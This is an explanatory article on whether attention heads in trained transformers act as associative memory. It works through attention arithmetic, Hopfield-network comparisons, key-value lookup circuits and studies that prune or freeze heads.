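# Do trained transformer attention heads behave like associative memory?

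## What an attention head computes, and what it would mean for it to retrieve

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design in which attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. An associative memory stores items and recovers one when given something similar to it, or something paired with it, instead of an address. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues connected the two in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) by showing that one retrieval step in a modern Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory with continuous states, has the same formula as an attention head.

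That result is about the equations. It doesn't settle what heads do in trained models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, because training sets the numbers in the formula, and the same formula can do quite different things with different numbers. "Retrieve" can also mean several things, some of which are true of every attention head, while others would be surprising to find in even one.

### From tokens to a weighted average

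A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 of them in BERT). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and mixes in information about the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer consists of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, and a set of attention heads, which move information between positions.

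A head makes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, using three learned matrices. The query is the vector a position searches with. The key is the vector on which other positions match it, and the value is the vector it hands over when they read it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the whole computation in one line:

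$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. For each position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every key the position may read, then divides each product by the square root of d_k to get the scores. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives attention weights that are never negative and sum to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a fourth learned matrix converts the average into a vector that the head can add to the residual stream.

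The weights depend only on the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps those differences from becoming too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors has a variance equal to the number of entries in each vector. Without the division, keys with many entries would therefore tend to produce very large scores, and the softmax's gradients would become too small for training to change the weights much.

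Each transformer layer runs several heads in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, and the smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own output to the residual stream. So it makes sense to ask whether a particular head retrieves, and to expect the answer to differ from head to head.

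BERT and GPT-type models differ in which tokens a head can read. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides, so a BERT head can read the entire input. GPT-type models, including Llama, learn to predict the next token, which would be trivial if their heads could read it. A mask therefore sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The first token can read only itself, every later token can read the first, and the store of keys and values grows by one entry per token, whereas in BERT every position has the same store. BERT's input also contains a classification token at the start and separator tokens between passages, and heads can read these although they carry no words of the text.

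### Four tokens by hand

In the text "The cat sat down", a head working at "down" in a GPT-type model can read all four tokens. If the keys have four entries, the divisor is 2. If the query at "down" has a dot product of 1 with the key of "cat" and 0 with the other three keys, the scores are 0.5 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, a score gap of 0.5. The exponentials are 1.65 and three 1s, which sum to 4.65, so "cat" gets a weight of 0.355 and each of the other tokens gets 0.215.

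Now make the query ten times as long and leave its direction alone. The gap becomes 5, the exponential for "cat" becomes 148.4, and "cat" takes 98% of the weight. With some made-up values of two entries each, the outputs are these:

| Token | Value | Weight at gap 0.5 | Weight at gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (4, 0) | 0.215 | 0.007 |
| cat | (0, 8) | 0.355 | 0.980 |
| sat | (0, 0) | 0.215 | 0.007 |
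| down | (4, 4) | 0.215 | 0.007 |
| **Output** | | **(1.72, 3.70)** | **(0.05, 7.87)** |

The plain average of the four values is (2, 3). With the small gap, the output is close to that average and doesn't resemble any one token's value. With the large gap, the output is very close to the value of "cat". The best match was "cat" in both cases, so the outputs differ only because the margin changed.

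The gap a head needs between its best score and the rest also depends on the number of tokens. If the best key scores g above n − 1 other keys, all tied, its weight is e^g / (e^g + n − 1). A gap of 5 gives it 98% of the weight among four tokens but only 13% among a thousand. To reach 90%, a head needs a gap of about 3.3 with four tokens and 9.1 with a thousand. A head that picks out one token in a short sentence can therefore end up averaging over many tokens in a long document, unless the gap grows too.

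### Recovering a thing, and recovering its partner

In auto-association, a damaged or partial copy of a pattern brings back the whole pattern, as when a few features glimpsed across a badly lit street bring back an old friend's face. In hetero-association, one item brings back a different item stored with it, as when the face brings back the friend's name. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) give a similar example, in which a picture of a strawberry calls up its smell and taste, even when the picture is distorted. They treat such error correction as part of what makes a memory associative.

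The standard model of auto-association comes from Hopfield (1982), *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. The paper's example of a stored item is a journal reference by Kramers and Wannier, which an ideal memory would return in full from only the year and the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield's network consists of on-off units that repeatedly update one another until they settle. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, a starting state with up to five wrong units ended at the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong units, the figure fell to about 20%, twice the chance rate.

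In *Memory*, a popular article from the same year, Hopfield contrasts this with a computer, which he compares to a very tall library with one book on each floor, where one has to know the floor to get the book. He also describes how associative recall can fail. Given an even mixture of two people's names, a purely linear memory returns the average of their telephone numbers, which is useless. The head in the worked example returned a similar average at the small gap.

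The softmax can keep a head from returning an average of its stored values. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, class it as a "separation operator", a function that pushes similar memories apart. They note that always taking the single best match would separate memories perfectly, but a little noise in the query could then make the system return the wrong item. The softmax is a compromise between averaging and taking the single best match, and the score gap determines where a head falls between them.

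Gershman and colleagues also classify a memory as auto-associative if its keys and values are the same, and hetero-associative if they differ. Attention heads have separate matrices for keys and values, so in principle they are suited to hetero-association. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) illustrates hetero-associative recall with Paris as the key and the Eiffel Tower as the value. The example can mislead about what a head stores, because a head's keys and values come from the text in front of the model, and the model discards them when it has finished with that text. Anything the head keeps from training is in its weights.

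### Five claims

"This head retrieves" can mean any of five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. Evidence for one claim does not establish the next, and for each of the first four, it is easy to describe a head that satisfies that claim but not the next one.

1. The formula matches. The head's equation is the equation of a retrieval step in an associative memory. This holds by construction, for an untrained head with random weights as much as for a trained one, so no measurement on BERT or Llama could count against it. Even as algebra it comes with conditions. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states the match for a single head whose projection matrices are identities, meaning that queries, keys and values are the raw vectors themselves. Ramsauer and colleagues reach the general case by multiplying the Hopfield result by a value matrix afterwards. The head in the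 worked example satisfies the formula at a gap of 0.5, where it hardly selects at all.

2. The weights concentrate on few tokens. One can check this by counting how many weights it takes to reach 0.90 of the total: all four in the example at the small gap, one at the large gap. But a head that always reads the token immediately before the current one concentrates perfectly, whatever the tokens are.

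3. The head finds its target by content and not by position. Position is an easy thing for a head to use. Vaswani and colleagues chose their position signals, a set of sine and cosine waves, in the hope that heads would easily learn to read at a fixed distance. The obvious test is to move the target elsewhere in the text and see whether the weight moves with it. A head can pass that test and still recover nothing new, for instance by reading an earlier "cat" from a later "cat" and handing over only the information that the word was "cat".

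4. Keys decide where the head reads, and values decide what it gets. Elhage and colleagues show that the arithmetic always keeps the two apart, in what they call the QK and OV circuits. Gershman and colleagues compare the arrangement to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject and tells the reader nothing about it. *Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests a linguistic version, in which the key holds a role such as "subject" and the value holds whatever fills it. Whether training makes use of the separation is an empirical matter, since keys and values both come from the same residual stream and could carry much the same information. An ordinary lookup table would satisfy this claim, and a lookup table has no attractors, which are stable states that nearby starting states settle into.

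5. The update descends an energy towards a stored pattern. Krotov and colleagues picture the state of such a memory as a ball rolling downhill, with the stored memories at the bottoms of the valleys, so that small errors in the starting point correct themselves on the way down. Their network runs until it settles, while a transformer stops after a fixed number of layers. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) makes the equivalence with attention conditional on applying the Hopfield update once. A trained head does apply it once. Its output then joins the outputs of other heads in the residual stream, and the next layer forms new queries from the total with different matrices, so nothing in the architecture guarantees a second step down the same slope.

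The last claim requires more of the dynamics than the others do, but it also concerns a somewhat different kind of memory. Descending towards a stored pattern is auto-association, whereas finding a value by its key is hetero-association. A head could therefore look up values perfectly without having a meaningful energy landscape.

### Why the weights are not enough

Much of the evidence on heads starts from attention maps, grids that show how much weight each position gives to each other position. These weights alone don't show what each position adds to the head's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that the output is a sum of weighted vectors, so a long vector with a modest weight can add more to it than a short one with a large weight.

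*Contribution Weights* (2026) measures how much each token adds to the output's length along the output's own direction. A token's contribution is negative if its vector points against the output. In the example at the small gap, "cat" contributes 63% of the output, "down" 28%, "The" 9% and "sat" nothing, although an attention map would show the last three as identical, at 0.215 each. Trained models contain more extreme cases, such as attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a lot of weight but contribute little content. Attention maps also don't show how much each head writes to the residual stream, because a head's weights sum to 1 whether it writes a large vector or almost nothing.

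Measuring what a head contributes requires an intervention, and two kinds are common in this literature. An ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the model then does worse at something, it needed the component for that on those inputs. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) sets the outputs of single heads to zero. A large drop in performance under ablation does not by itself favour any of the stronger claims, because a head that reads by position can matter as much as one that reads by content.

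A swap, or interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from a run on a different prompt. If the model's answer changes to match the second prompt, the vector carried the information that differs between the prompts.

Suppose that in a second prompt the key at the first position matches the query and the key at the second position does not. Putting those two keys into the large-gap example moves 98% of the weight from "cat" to "The", and the output becomes (3.95, 0.08), although the values haven't changed. Putting in the second prompt's values instead leaves the weights the same and changes only the vectors they are applied to. Both effects on the head's own output follow from the formula. Only an experiment can show whether the model's final answer changes accordingly, since later layers may ignore this head's output, or other heads may supply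 the old answer.

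## The case that heads do key-value lookup without attractors

Researchers who study trained transformers head by head usually describe a head as a learned lookup. In one step, the head matches on one kind of information and returns another, so its output need not resemble the query. This description requires no energy function and no state that settles into an attractor.

### One matrix for where, one for what

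A head has four learned matrices, but Elhage and colleagues show that they only ever act in pairs. If x_i is the residual stream vector at the reading position and x_j the vector at a position it may read, the head writes

$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Most of their small models have 12 heads per layer with 64 entries each, and so a residual stream of 768 entries, which gives these shapes:

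| Matrix | Shape | With 12 heads of 64 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | make the query, key and value |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | turns the averaged value into an output |
| W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 | scores one position against another |
| W_OV = W_O W_V | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768 | turns what a position holds into what the head writes |

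The two products are large matrices, but each has a rank of at most 64. A head can therefore match on at most 64 of the 768 directions in the residual stream, and it can copy from a different set of at most 64. The keys are also somewhat arbitrary, which is awkward for the comparison with a Hopfield network, where the keys are the stored patterns. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the head's behaviour unchanged.

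In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, multiplying these matrices by the token vectors gives two tables. The first shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier token, and the second shows how reading a token changes the probability of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the second table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded from such tables that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied, meaning that reading a token raised the probability of that same token.

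The split also causes mistakes. Suppose a head reads an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", and reading "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head then promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the second table's output doesn't depend on whether the head read "keep" from "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

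The factorisation can't itself be evidence for lookup, because it would also hold for random weights and for the version of the Hopfield result with a value matrix. Evidence for lookup requires that training put different information into the two matrices.

### The same match with different content

At least one trained model has an attention head that does key-value lookup. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that they could trace the few remaining connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early feed-forward layer computes a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double marks, and a type signal, which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.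 A later head uses the detector as its key and the type signal as its value.

A made-up version with three entries per position shows the arithmetic. Let the entries be the detector, the type and a constant 1, so that a double mark is (1, 1, 1), a single mark is (1, −1, 1), and any other token is (0, 0, 1). Ignoring the division by the square root of d_head, let

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\6&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

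When the head reads one opening mark and two other tokens, the scores are 6, 0 and 0, so the mark gets 99.5% of the weight. The attention map is the same for double and single marks, but the head writes +0.995 into the type entry for a double mark and −0.995 for a single one.

Gao and colleagues tested the real circuit by ablation. Replacing everything outside it with average values left performance on the task intact, and removing the circuit destroyed that performance. A second circuit, which tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string, needs two heads. The first creates the key for the lookup by copying the name "current" to the position where the code assigns the variable its value. When "current" appears again, the second head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type.

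Forcing weights to zero discourages a model from spreading one concept over many channels, so some of the neatness probably comes from the method. The evidence is thinner for an ordinary dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, along with maps that translate between their activations, and changed the sparse model's type signal from double to single. When they carried the change over to the dense model, its probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The dense model evidently uses something like the type signal, but the experiment doesn't show that a single head's values carry it.

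### Weights as a store of pairs

So far the stored items have been keys and values in the text, but a related view treats the weight matrices as associative memories too. It goes back to Kohonen (1972), whose memory Gershman and colleagues describe as an early formal version of key-value storage. This memory stores a pair by adding the outer product of an output vector v and an input vector u (the matrix with entries v_a u_b) to its existing matrix, and is read by multiplying that matrix by an input.

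Take two pairs of words that often occur together, "Barack" followed by "Obama" and "Los" followed by "Angeles". Let the inputs be (1, 0) for "Barack" and (0, 1) for "Los", and the outputs (0, 1) for "Obama" and (1, 0) for "Angeles". Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

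and multiplying W by "Barack" gives (0, 1), which is exactly "Obama".

Recall is perfect because the inputs are orthogonal. Now move "Los" to (0.6, 0.8), so that its dot product with "Barack" is 0.6. The matrix becomes

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Barack" returns (0.6, 1), a score of 1 for "Obama" and 0.6 for "Angeles". The right answer still wins, with a smaller margin. If the second pair is twice as strong as the first, perhaps because it is more common in the training text, "Barack" returns (1.2, 1) and the memory answers "Angeles". Nothing in the multiplication corrects the error.

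Real models have many more dimensions, which makes errors much smaller. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that random vectors with d entries are nearly orthogonal, with typical overlaps of about 1/√d, or 0.09 for the 128 entries in its experiments. If inputs and outputs are both random, each unrelated pair adds an error of about 1/d, with a random sign, to the score of a wrong answer, so n pairs add about √n/d. The error stays small as long as n is well below d², the number of entries in the matrix. The exact results include logarithms. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a proof by Nichani and colleagues (2024) that this kind of memory works when d² is much larger than n(log n)⁴. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives the best achievable capacity in terms of the ratio n log n / d².

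Trained models may not store information this way, despite the capacity results. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) contrasts associative storage with a competing "geometric" kind, in which the token vectors take on a structure that reflects the data. Geometric storage is impossible when the token vectors are random and frozen, because they can't change to reflect the data.

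### How training writes the pairs

Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces such sums when the token vectors are fixed. Write w_E(z) for the vector of an input token z and w_U(k) for the vector of a possible next token k. Each training step adds to the matrix an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{z,k}p(z)\,\big[\,p(k\mid z)-\hat p(k\mid z)\,\big]\;w_U(k)\,w_E(z)^{\top}$$

where p is the frequency in the data and p̂ the model's current prediction. The step strengthens pairs that the model underrates and weakens pairs that it overrates. Gershman and colleagues report a still more general theorem, due to Irie and colleagues, under which any linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its starting weights plus a sum of outer products of past inputs and error signals. Being a sum of outer products is thus almost as cheap a property as matching the attention formula. It becomes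 informative only if one can name the pairs in advance and then find them in the trained weights.

Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on text generated from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, using 65 distinct characters. Within a sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character, which was chosen anew for each sequence. A model can learn the other letter pairs during training, but it has to get a trigger's successor from earlier in the sequence. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

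For the detailed analysis, they froze the token vectors and several other matrices at random values and worked out which pairs the remaining matrices would need to store. One matrix has to link each position to the one before it. A second links a token to the label that the first head attaches to the position after that token, and a third links the token that the second head reads to a prediction of that same token. Together these make an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. The feed-forward layer can store the ordinary letter pairs. To test this, they measured how often each matrix's strongest output for an input was the intended partner. The intended pairs appeared in the attention matrices, and when the model trained only on the successors, its accuracy on them became nearly perfect. When everything trained together, the match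 got slightly worse late in training, as the feed-forward layer seemed to start using the induction head's output.

Training the matrices that decide where to read had no effect until the output matrix had learned its pairs. The output matrix could learn them even while attention was nearly uniform. When a trigger occurs for the second time, its correct successor is certain to be somewhere in the text, while other characters are there only by chance, so averaging over the whole text still gives a usable signal.

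In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) find a similar order with natural text and without freezing anything. They approximate the weights early in training by the largest terms of the gradients. If s is the number of steps and η the learning rate, the output matrix grows in proportion to sη and reflects how often words appear next to each other. The value matrices grow roughly as (sη)² and combine those frequencies with a record of which words appear earlier in the same text. The query-key matrices grow roughly as (sη)⁴, so they grow much more slowly at first. In a three-layer attention-only model trained on children's stories, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and still above 0.7 after 100.

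They also compared the theory with Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with published training checkpoints. Early in training, the match was strong for the attention weights in every layer except the first, but it weakened as the layers specialised. The comparison is coarse because it averages over heads and looks only at correlations between tokens. It still raises a difficulty for the lookup reading, because in the early formula the statistics that determine which tokens attract attention are built from the same ones that turn an attended token into a prediction. At that stage, keys and values do not yet have the separate roles they have in the quotation-mark circuit, so any clean separation in a finished model would have to develop later.

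### Two stores

A trained head therefore has access to two collections of key-value pairs, which researchers often call by the same name. They are easy to confuse because, as Gershman and colleagues show, multiplying a query by a sum of outer products gives the stored values, each weighted by its key's dot product with the query, which is attention without the softmax. The two collections differ in where their pairs come from and how long they last.

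| | Pairs in the current text | Pairs in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | a key and a value for each token | learned links between input and output directions |
| Where they come from | the model's processing of this text | training |
| How the model reads them | query-key matching and softmax | multiplication by a matrix |
| Evidence that can test them | moving the target; swapping keys or values between prompts; prompts with invented pairs | looking for predicted pairs in the matrices; comparing weights with word statistics; questions whose answer is not in the prompt |

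A single head can depend on both its weights and the text. When Bietti and colleagues used the same trigger characters in every sequence, the second-layer head became active only after those triggers. It stored the list of triggers in its weights and read each trigger's successor from the text. An attention map from that model would show the head reading the right successor, but not that it ignores every other repeated character.

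Attention layers can store facts learned in training, as feed-forward layers do. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which a shallow transformer stores facts in its attention matrices and its feed-forward layer together. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) separates the two roles, in a model that combines an induction head with a feed-forward network holding what the model learned in training. A correct answer to a factual question therefore shows that the fact is somewhere in the model's weights, but not that any head looked it up.

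### How lookup differs from Hopfield retrieval

If heads do key-value lookup, we should be able to change what a head outputs without changing where it attends. This is impossible in the strict Hopfield case, where keys and values are the same vectors, because altering a stored pattern changes both what it matches and what it returns. The version with a value matrix does allow it, so a successful swap of values would support the claim that keys and values have separate roles, but it wouldn't rule out an energy function.

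Repeating the operation is a better way to tell lookup from Hopfield retrieval. A second Hopfield step should bring the state closer to the same stored pattern, whereas a second lookup uses the first answer as a new query. After "Barack" returns "Obama", the second lookup searches for what goes with "Obama". In the orthogonal two-pair example it returns "Angeles", because the same numbers represent "Obama" as an output and "Los" as an input. The lookup reading also gives no reason to expect a head to repair a damaged query, beyond what a wide score gap already provides.

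Attention that ignores content would count against lookup, and some heads clearly work this way. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attend mainly by position. Gao and colleagues found another in a circuit that decides how many brackets should close a list. Its query is close to zero and its key is the same everywhere, so it averages an "open bracket" signal over the text. Longer lists dilute the average, and the model starts closing nested lists with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues could also provoke this error in dense models of similar ability. If most heads in large models were like this one, lookup would be a poor general description, even if it fits the quotation-mark circuit well.

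The other result that would count against key-value lookup is a failure to separate the effects of keys and values. If swapping either one changed a model's answer in the same way, or if neither swap worked without the other, keys and values would hold much the same information, and calling one an address and the other its content would add nothing.

Testing whether a head keeps keys and values separate takes care in a deep model, because one head's output can become part of a later head's key, as in the variable-tracking circuit. Replacing a value in one layer may then change where the later head attends. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to prevent this by recording all the attention weights in a first run and holding them fixed in a second. Without that step, swapping values can make a head seem to mix keys and values even when it keeps them separate.

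## The case that heads mostly average, follow position or do something other than retrieve

The quotation-mark circuit shows that a head can do lookup, but GPT-2 small alone has 144 heads. A sceptic can accept every documented case and still think retrieval is a poor description of heads in general. Retrieval requires attention weights that depend on what the text contains, and in many heads the weights hardly change with the content. Researchers have replaced such weights with a fixed pattern, or removed the heads, and the models worked about as well. On this view, the associative-memory formula describes what those heads could have done, but they learned to do something simpler in training.

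### Pruning and fixing heads in translation models

The early evidence comes from translation models, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied an encoder with 48 heads. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell at the same relative position at least 90% of the time, which in practice meant the token just before or just after. They then multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 in English-to-Russian translation. On film subtitles, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

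Positional heads were among the last to be removed, which supports the sceptical view, but so were heads that follow grammar. In the subtitle model, the best head for linking an object to its verb put its largest weight on the right word 84% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the word at the most common distance. For linking adjectives and nouns, the best head beat that method by only one percentage point.

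Most of the heads in a layer can be nearly redundant, but this varies within a model. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, this lowered accuracy on a sentence-comparison task by at most 0.96 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a translation model, it lowered BLEU by at most 1.96 points in the encoder, but by 18.89 in the last layer where the decoder reads the source sentence.

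If the important encoder heads mostly read neighbouring tokens, training may not need to learn their weights. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed the attention weights of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer before training. Three of these heads read the current, previous and next token respectively. The other four spread their weight over the earlier words, the later words or the whole sentence, with more weight towards one end. English-to-German translation scored 24.63 BLEU, against 25.02 with all heads learned, and fixing the eighth head as well gave 24.64. Vietnamese-to-English translation, with only 133,000 training sentences, improved from 26.15 to 29.16.

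When Raganato and colleagues switched off the one learned head, accuracy at distinguishing the senses of ambiguous German words fell from 83.4% to 81.6%. German-to-English translation lost 0.78 BLEU with a six-layer decoder and 4.05 with a one-layer decoder, so a deep decoder can apparently make up for much of what the encoder lacks. The decoder's attention, including its attention to the source sentence, remained learned throughout.

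In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) extended the test to language modelling and summarisation. One variant replaces the query-key products with a matrix R that has an entry for every pair of positions, so a head computes softmax(R)V. Training can adjust R, but it is the same for every text, so only the values depend on the words. In the table, perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), and ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary.

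| Attention pattern | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Language modelling (perplexity) | Summarisation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From queries and keys | 27.67 | 41.57 | 38.21 | 35.77 |
| Learned, same for every text | 27.27 | 41.12 | 40.60 | 33.10 |
| Random, never trained | 23.89 | 38.31 | 50.52 | – |

Translation quality hardly dropped when the attention pattern didn't depend on the input words, but performance on language modelling and summarisation dropped more. On a dialogue task, the input-independent version beat ordinary attention. These results support the sceptical view for some tasks. They show that a model can work without matching queries to keys if it is trained that way from the start, but they don't show that heads in an ordinary model ignore content.

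### Later and larger models

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they selected the 36 of its 144 heads whose attention varied least between texts. They froze each selected head's attention weights at their average pattern, then finished training. Perplexity ended 0.77% above that of the ordinary model. Choosing 36 heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled that increase. When they froze half the heads, perplexity ended 2.49% above the ordinary model's. With a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% for a quarter of the heads and 2.03% for half.

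Freezing the heads at the end of training was much more harmful, at 8.2%. This suggests that the small losses were partly due to the rest of the model having time to adjust, and that the 0.77% figure understates how much the finished model relied on these heads' attention weights. The selection method also favours heads that spread their attention widely, because it adds up squared differences between weights. These are tiny when a head divides its weight among a thousand tokens, even if content determines the division. In Qwen3-4B, a larger model that received no further training, freezing 10% of the heads lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 points, and freezing more heads lowered it further.

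Freezing the weights of a quarter of a model's heads need not damage recall. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on a synthetic task in which a model reads eight key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. When they tested with 64 pairs, the model with frozen heads got 54.4% right, and the ordinary one got less than 30%. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task didn't help consistently. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, attribute most of the gap between fixed and input-dependent attention to the fact that fixed attention can't form induction heads. If they are right, much of the need for content matching lies in one kind of head.

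*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) applies pruning to larger models, removing heads from the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B and three models of similar size and rescaling the residual stream to compensate. The method did better than other pruning methods across 27 datasets, but that doesn't show the removed heads were useless. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the redundancy to heads that put superfluous attention weight on the first token.

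A pruned head may have been retrieving something that the benchmark didn't measure. Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, set 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL to zero. Perplexity improved by 0.92 on WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles that was also used to identify the heads as redundant. However, the model reproduced 91.5% fewer memorised training passages word for word. The removed heads may have helped to recall those passages, but a single wrong token spoils verbatim recall, so removing that many heads could disrupt it even if none of them stored anything.

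Some heads appear to hold memorised sequences in their weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, sorted the heads of a two-layer attention-only model into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and a remainder. Removing heads in the remainder mainly hurt the prediction of common token sequences, sometimes with gaps between the tokens. Such a head returns a learned continuation, which is recall from the weights, though a sceptic could count it as non-retrieving because it doesn't need to fetch an answer from the text.

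### Two kinds of nearness

Position also affects heads that respond to content, and a measure from human memory research can show the effects of both in one curve. In free-recall experiments, people study a list and then name its items in any order. After recalling one item, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list. The measure, called the lag-conditional recall probability, is the chance that the next item recalled was l places after the previous one on the list, with negative l for items before it.

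Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, adapted this to attention heads, using GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. Each prompt had N = 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same tokens in the same order. For one prompt, a head's score at lag l is

$$S_l=\frac{1}{N-2|l|}\sum_{|l|<s\le N-|l|}a_{s+N,\;s+l}$$

where a_{i,j} is the attention score from position i to position j. At lag 0, this measures how strongly a token in the second copy attends to the same token in the first copy. At lag 1, it measures attention to the token that came next in the first copy. Averaging over ten random orders reduces the influence of related meanings.

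Many heads favoured recent tokens, and some in the early layers also favoured the start of the prompt. Other heads favoured tokens near the earlier occurrence of the current one. Mistry and colleagues compared lags from −10 to 10 and found that 20 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 45 of the 384 in GPT-2 medium scored highest at lag 1. After subtracting the recency trend in the small model, they fitted an exponential decay to the scores at positive lags. Its time constant averaged 3.1 tokens, so the effect shrinks by about 60% every three tokens. A few heads reached further, but none matched the broad range of human recall.

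Only 12% to 14% of the heads peaked at lag 1, which supports the sceptic, but those heads had a large effect on the output. When Mistry and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of heads with the highest induction scores, the model lost its preference for continuing the list in order. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had much less effect. The prompts are also poorly suited to counting positional heads, because a random list has no grammar. A head that links verbs to their objects has no such pairs to link in these lists, so its curve could look purely positional.

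### Heads that detect repeats

A head can match content without fetching anything new. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, claims that some heads test whether the current token has occurred before, much as a Bloom filter does. A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all initially off. To store an item, a program passes it to k hash functions, each of which selects a bit to switch on. To check an item, the program looks at the k bits selected for it. If one is off, the item is certainly new. If all are on, the item is probably old, but other items may have switched on the same bits. After n items, the rate of such false positives is about

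$$p\approx\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

which approaches 1 as the filter fills up.

Balogh tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". In four heads, repeated words attended to their earlier copy 51 to 146 times as strongly as unrepeated words attended to a random earlier position. In the next-highest head, the ratio was 2.7. In an earlier version of the study, the Bloom formula fitted one of the four heads clearly better than a logistic curve, a power law, a straight line or a model in which longer texts dilute the softmax.

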